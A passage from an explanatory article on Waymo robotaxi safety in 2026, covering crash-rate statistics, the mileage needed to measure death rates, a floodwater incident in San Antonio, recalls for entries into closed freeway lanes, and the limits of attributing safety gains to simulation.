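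A more serious objection is that the human figures cover all drivers, including drunk drivers, beginners, and people in old cars without automatic braking. A rate 68% below that average does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Driving conditions can also differ within the same area. A taxi operator chooses which streets its cars use and can suspend service in bad weather, while a person who has to get home may drive anyway. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a difference in the mix of roads could shift the result in either direction.

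Chance has little effect on the measured reduction at this scale. At the average US rate given earlier, 200 million miles of human driving would include about 390 police-reported crashes. A fleet with a rate 68% lower would have about 124. Random variation would seldom move that number by more than 22, so the measured reduction would usually fall between about 62% and 74%. Teoh and colleagues used local rates and their own mileage, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly a reduction in common crashes can be measured.

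*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites Waymo's claim, made public by September, that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This does not contradict the Institute's lower figure, because serious crashes are a much narrower category. They are also rarer, so chance affects the figure more, and Waymo has an interest in a favourable result.

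Raw crash totals can exaggerate the risk. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company had also put more cars on the road. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the crash rate per million miles is falling.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are too rare for the same approach. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was lower than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

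Let $\lambda$ be the true number of deaths per mile. If deaths happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of driving $N$ miles without one is

$$P(0) = (1-\lambda)^N \approx e^{-\lambda N}.$$

A fleet no safer than human drivers could also have a long run without a death, by luck. For 95% confidence, the run has to be so long that such a fleet would manage it at most 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda N} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} = \frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

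A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have an 11% chance of driving 200 million miles with no deaths. If a fleet did drive that far without a death, the data would show with 95% confidence only that its rate was below 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles.

Every death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
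| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Even a much safer fleet would probably not pass at the first opportunity. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. The result also depends on which deaths are counted. If a speeding driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light and dies, the death belongs in a count of fatal crashes involving robotaxis, even though better driving software would probably not have prevented it.

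The assumption that deaths happen independently and at a steady rate is doubtful for a driverless fleet. Waymo changes its software regularly, so many of its miles were driven by versions no longer in use. When a human driver misreads a road sign, the next driver may well read it correctly, but Waymo's cars share software, so a fault in it can affect every car that comes to the same place.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

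On 20 April 2026, about ten weeks after Waymo showed its simulated cul-de-sac, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported the incident to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected floodwater that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio, Texas. Nobody was injured.

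The software had therefore identified the water as possibly too deep, but the car still drove into it, only more slowly. Slowing down is sensible in many uncertain situations on the road because it gives the car more time to respond and makes any collision less severe, but it doesn't protect against water deep enough to lift the car, and that depth may not be visible from the surface. A two-tonne car with a floor area of 8 square metres begins to float when the water is about 25 centimetres above its underside, if little leaks in. At half that height, the tyres have already lost half their load and about half their grip.

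The recall filing does not explain the software's choice. The software may have estimated the depth poorly, followed a rule that treated floodwater like other uncertain obstacles, or been trained in scenes where driving slowly through water had no bad consequences. No source found states that Waymo had trained its software on the cul-de-sac or any other generated flood. The February demonstration shows only that the company could simulate a flood, so the April accident cannot be counted as a case of simulated training that failed to transfer. The simulated scene was also a residential dead end under still water, whereas the accident happened on a faster road, and Waymo limited the defect to higher-speed roads.

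Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The restrictions reached all of them on 20 April, since Waymo owns the cars and controls where they go.

Degrave and colleagues restricted their plasma policy in a similar way, but Waymo's restrictions work only if the company can predict where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This suggests that the restrictions had not been enough.

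The restrictions were also only an interim remedy. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still in development and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it. No later filing with a finished remedy appears to be public.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's other main problem in 2026 was that its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed, a much more ordinary hazard than a flood.

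| Dates in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes or construction zones | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software by 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Made a change on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
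| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway service in all its markets |

The first two rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers a June recall of 3,871 vehicles. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. Near San Francisco, they drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo told the regulator that the software had missed the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

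Under the second explanation, better recognition alone would not fix the failure of avoidance. Suppose a car estimates a 2% chance of a collision if it stays behind a slow lorry and a 1% chance if it moves through a gap in the cones, so it chooses the gap. The 1% estimate leaves out the workers, trenches and parked machines that may be farther along the closed lane, and a simulator that contained only cones and empty tarmac would never correct it. The example shows only that a policy can enter one danger because it is trying to avoid another. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether its simulations left out such hazards.

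The June remedy made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones a higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported on 30 July that public rides returned later, starting in Phoenix.

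The entries began again on 1 October, about three months after the last car received the new software. Rivers takes the autumn figures from the filing for a second recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the clearest sequence, reporting that Waymo made its change on 6 November and that three cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones a few days later.

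On 11 November, after two other incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from all the state's freeways. On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into a construction zone, which CBS News places on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. It filed the second recall on 19 November and had no final remedy by the end of the month.

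On the same day, Waymo filed a recall for cars that responded badly to people directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had completed the software update for this recall on 6 November. NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier update, from late 2025, failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed that update.

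Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the second recall, so those events add nothing to its crash rate. A regulator can therefore reasonably consider a fleet too dangerous for freeways even if it has 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers. Even if a car enters a closed lane 24 times without hitting anyone, the true chance of a collision per entry could be as high as about 12%.

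The freeway events also came in groups. Thirteen entries in the spring fell on three days, seven of them on one day in May. The calculation of miles needed assumes that events are independent, which is hard to reconcile with this grouping. If seven cars that share a fault can enter the same closed lane, a single badly marked road could cause several deaths, and a fleet might drive 275 million miles before encountering such a road.

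### What the fleet record cannot separate

Waymo's low crash rate results from its whole operation. Waymo credits cameras, lidar and radar, which can partly cover for one another, and detailed maps that give the car information about a street before it arrives. The onboard check can reject a bad path, remote staff can help a car that can't work out how to proceed, and managers can suspend service in a flooded district. Engineers also learn from examples collected over millions of real miles a week. Simulation helps both in training the software and in testing it, which can stop a bad version from reaching the road.

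Very different contributions from simulation could produce the same total reduction of 68%, which leaves 32% of the human crash rate. If everything else cut crashes by 60%, simulation would only need to remove a fifth of the rest. If everything else cut crashes by 20%, simulation would need to remove 60% of the rest. The total could even be the same if simulation had made the software slightly worse and good sensors and maps had more than made up for it.

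More miles would make the total more precise but would not show how much each part contributed. Peng and colleagues could remove one feature at a time from their robot arm's training, but Waymo could not responsibly send out taxis with weaker training for comparison. Comparing successive software versions would not cleanly isolate the effect of training either, because a new release may come with new maps, operating limits or cities. The June remedy, for example, changed both the software and how Waymo ran the service.

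Waymo could get closer to an answer by training two copies of the software that differ only in whether their training included simulated floods. It could then send empty cars running each copy towards staged water of several depths on a closed track. Waymo could also check whether the simulator's failure rate for each hazard matches the rate on the track, since Bahnam and colleagues' drone simulator predicted crash rates badly. For closed lanes, Waymo already has two dozen real cases from its fleet to check its simulations against.
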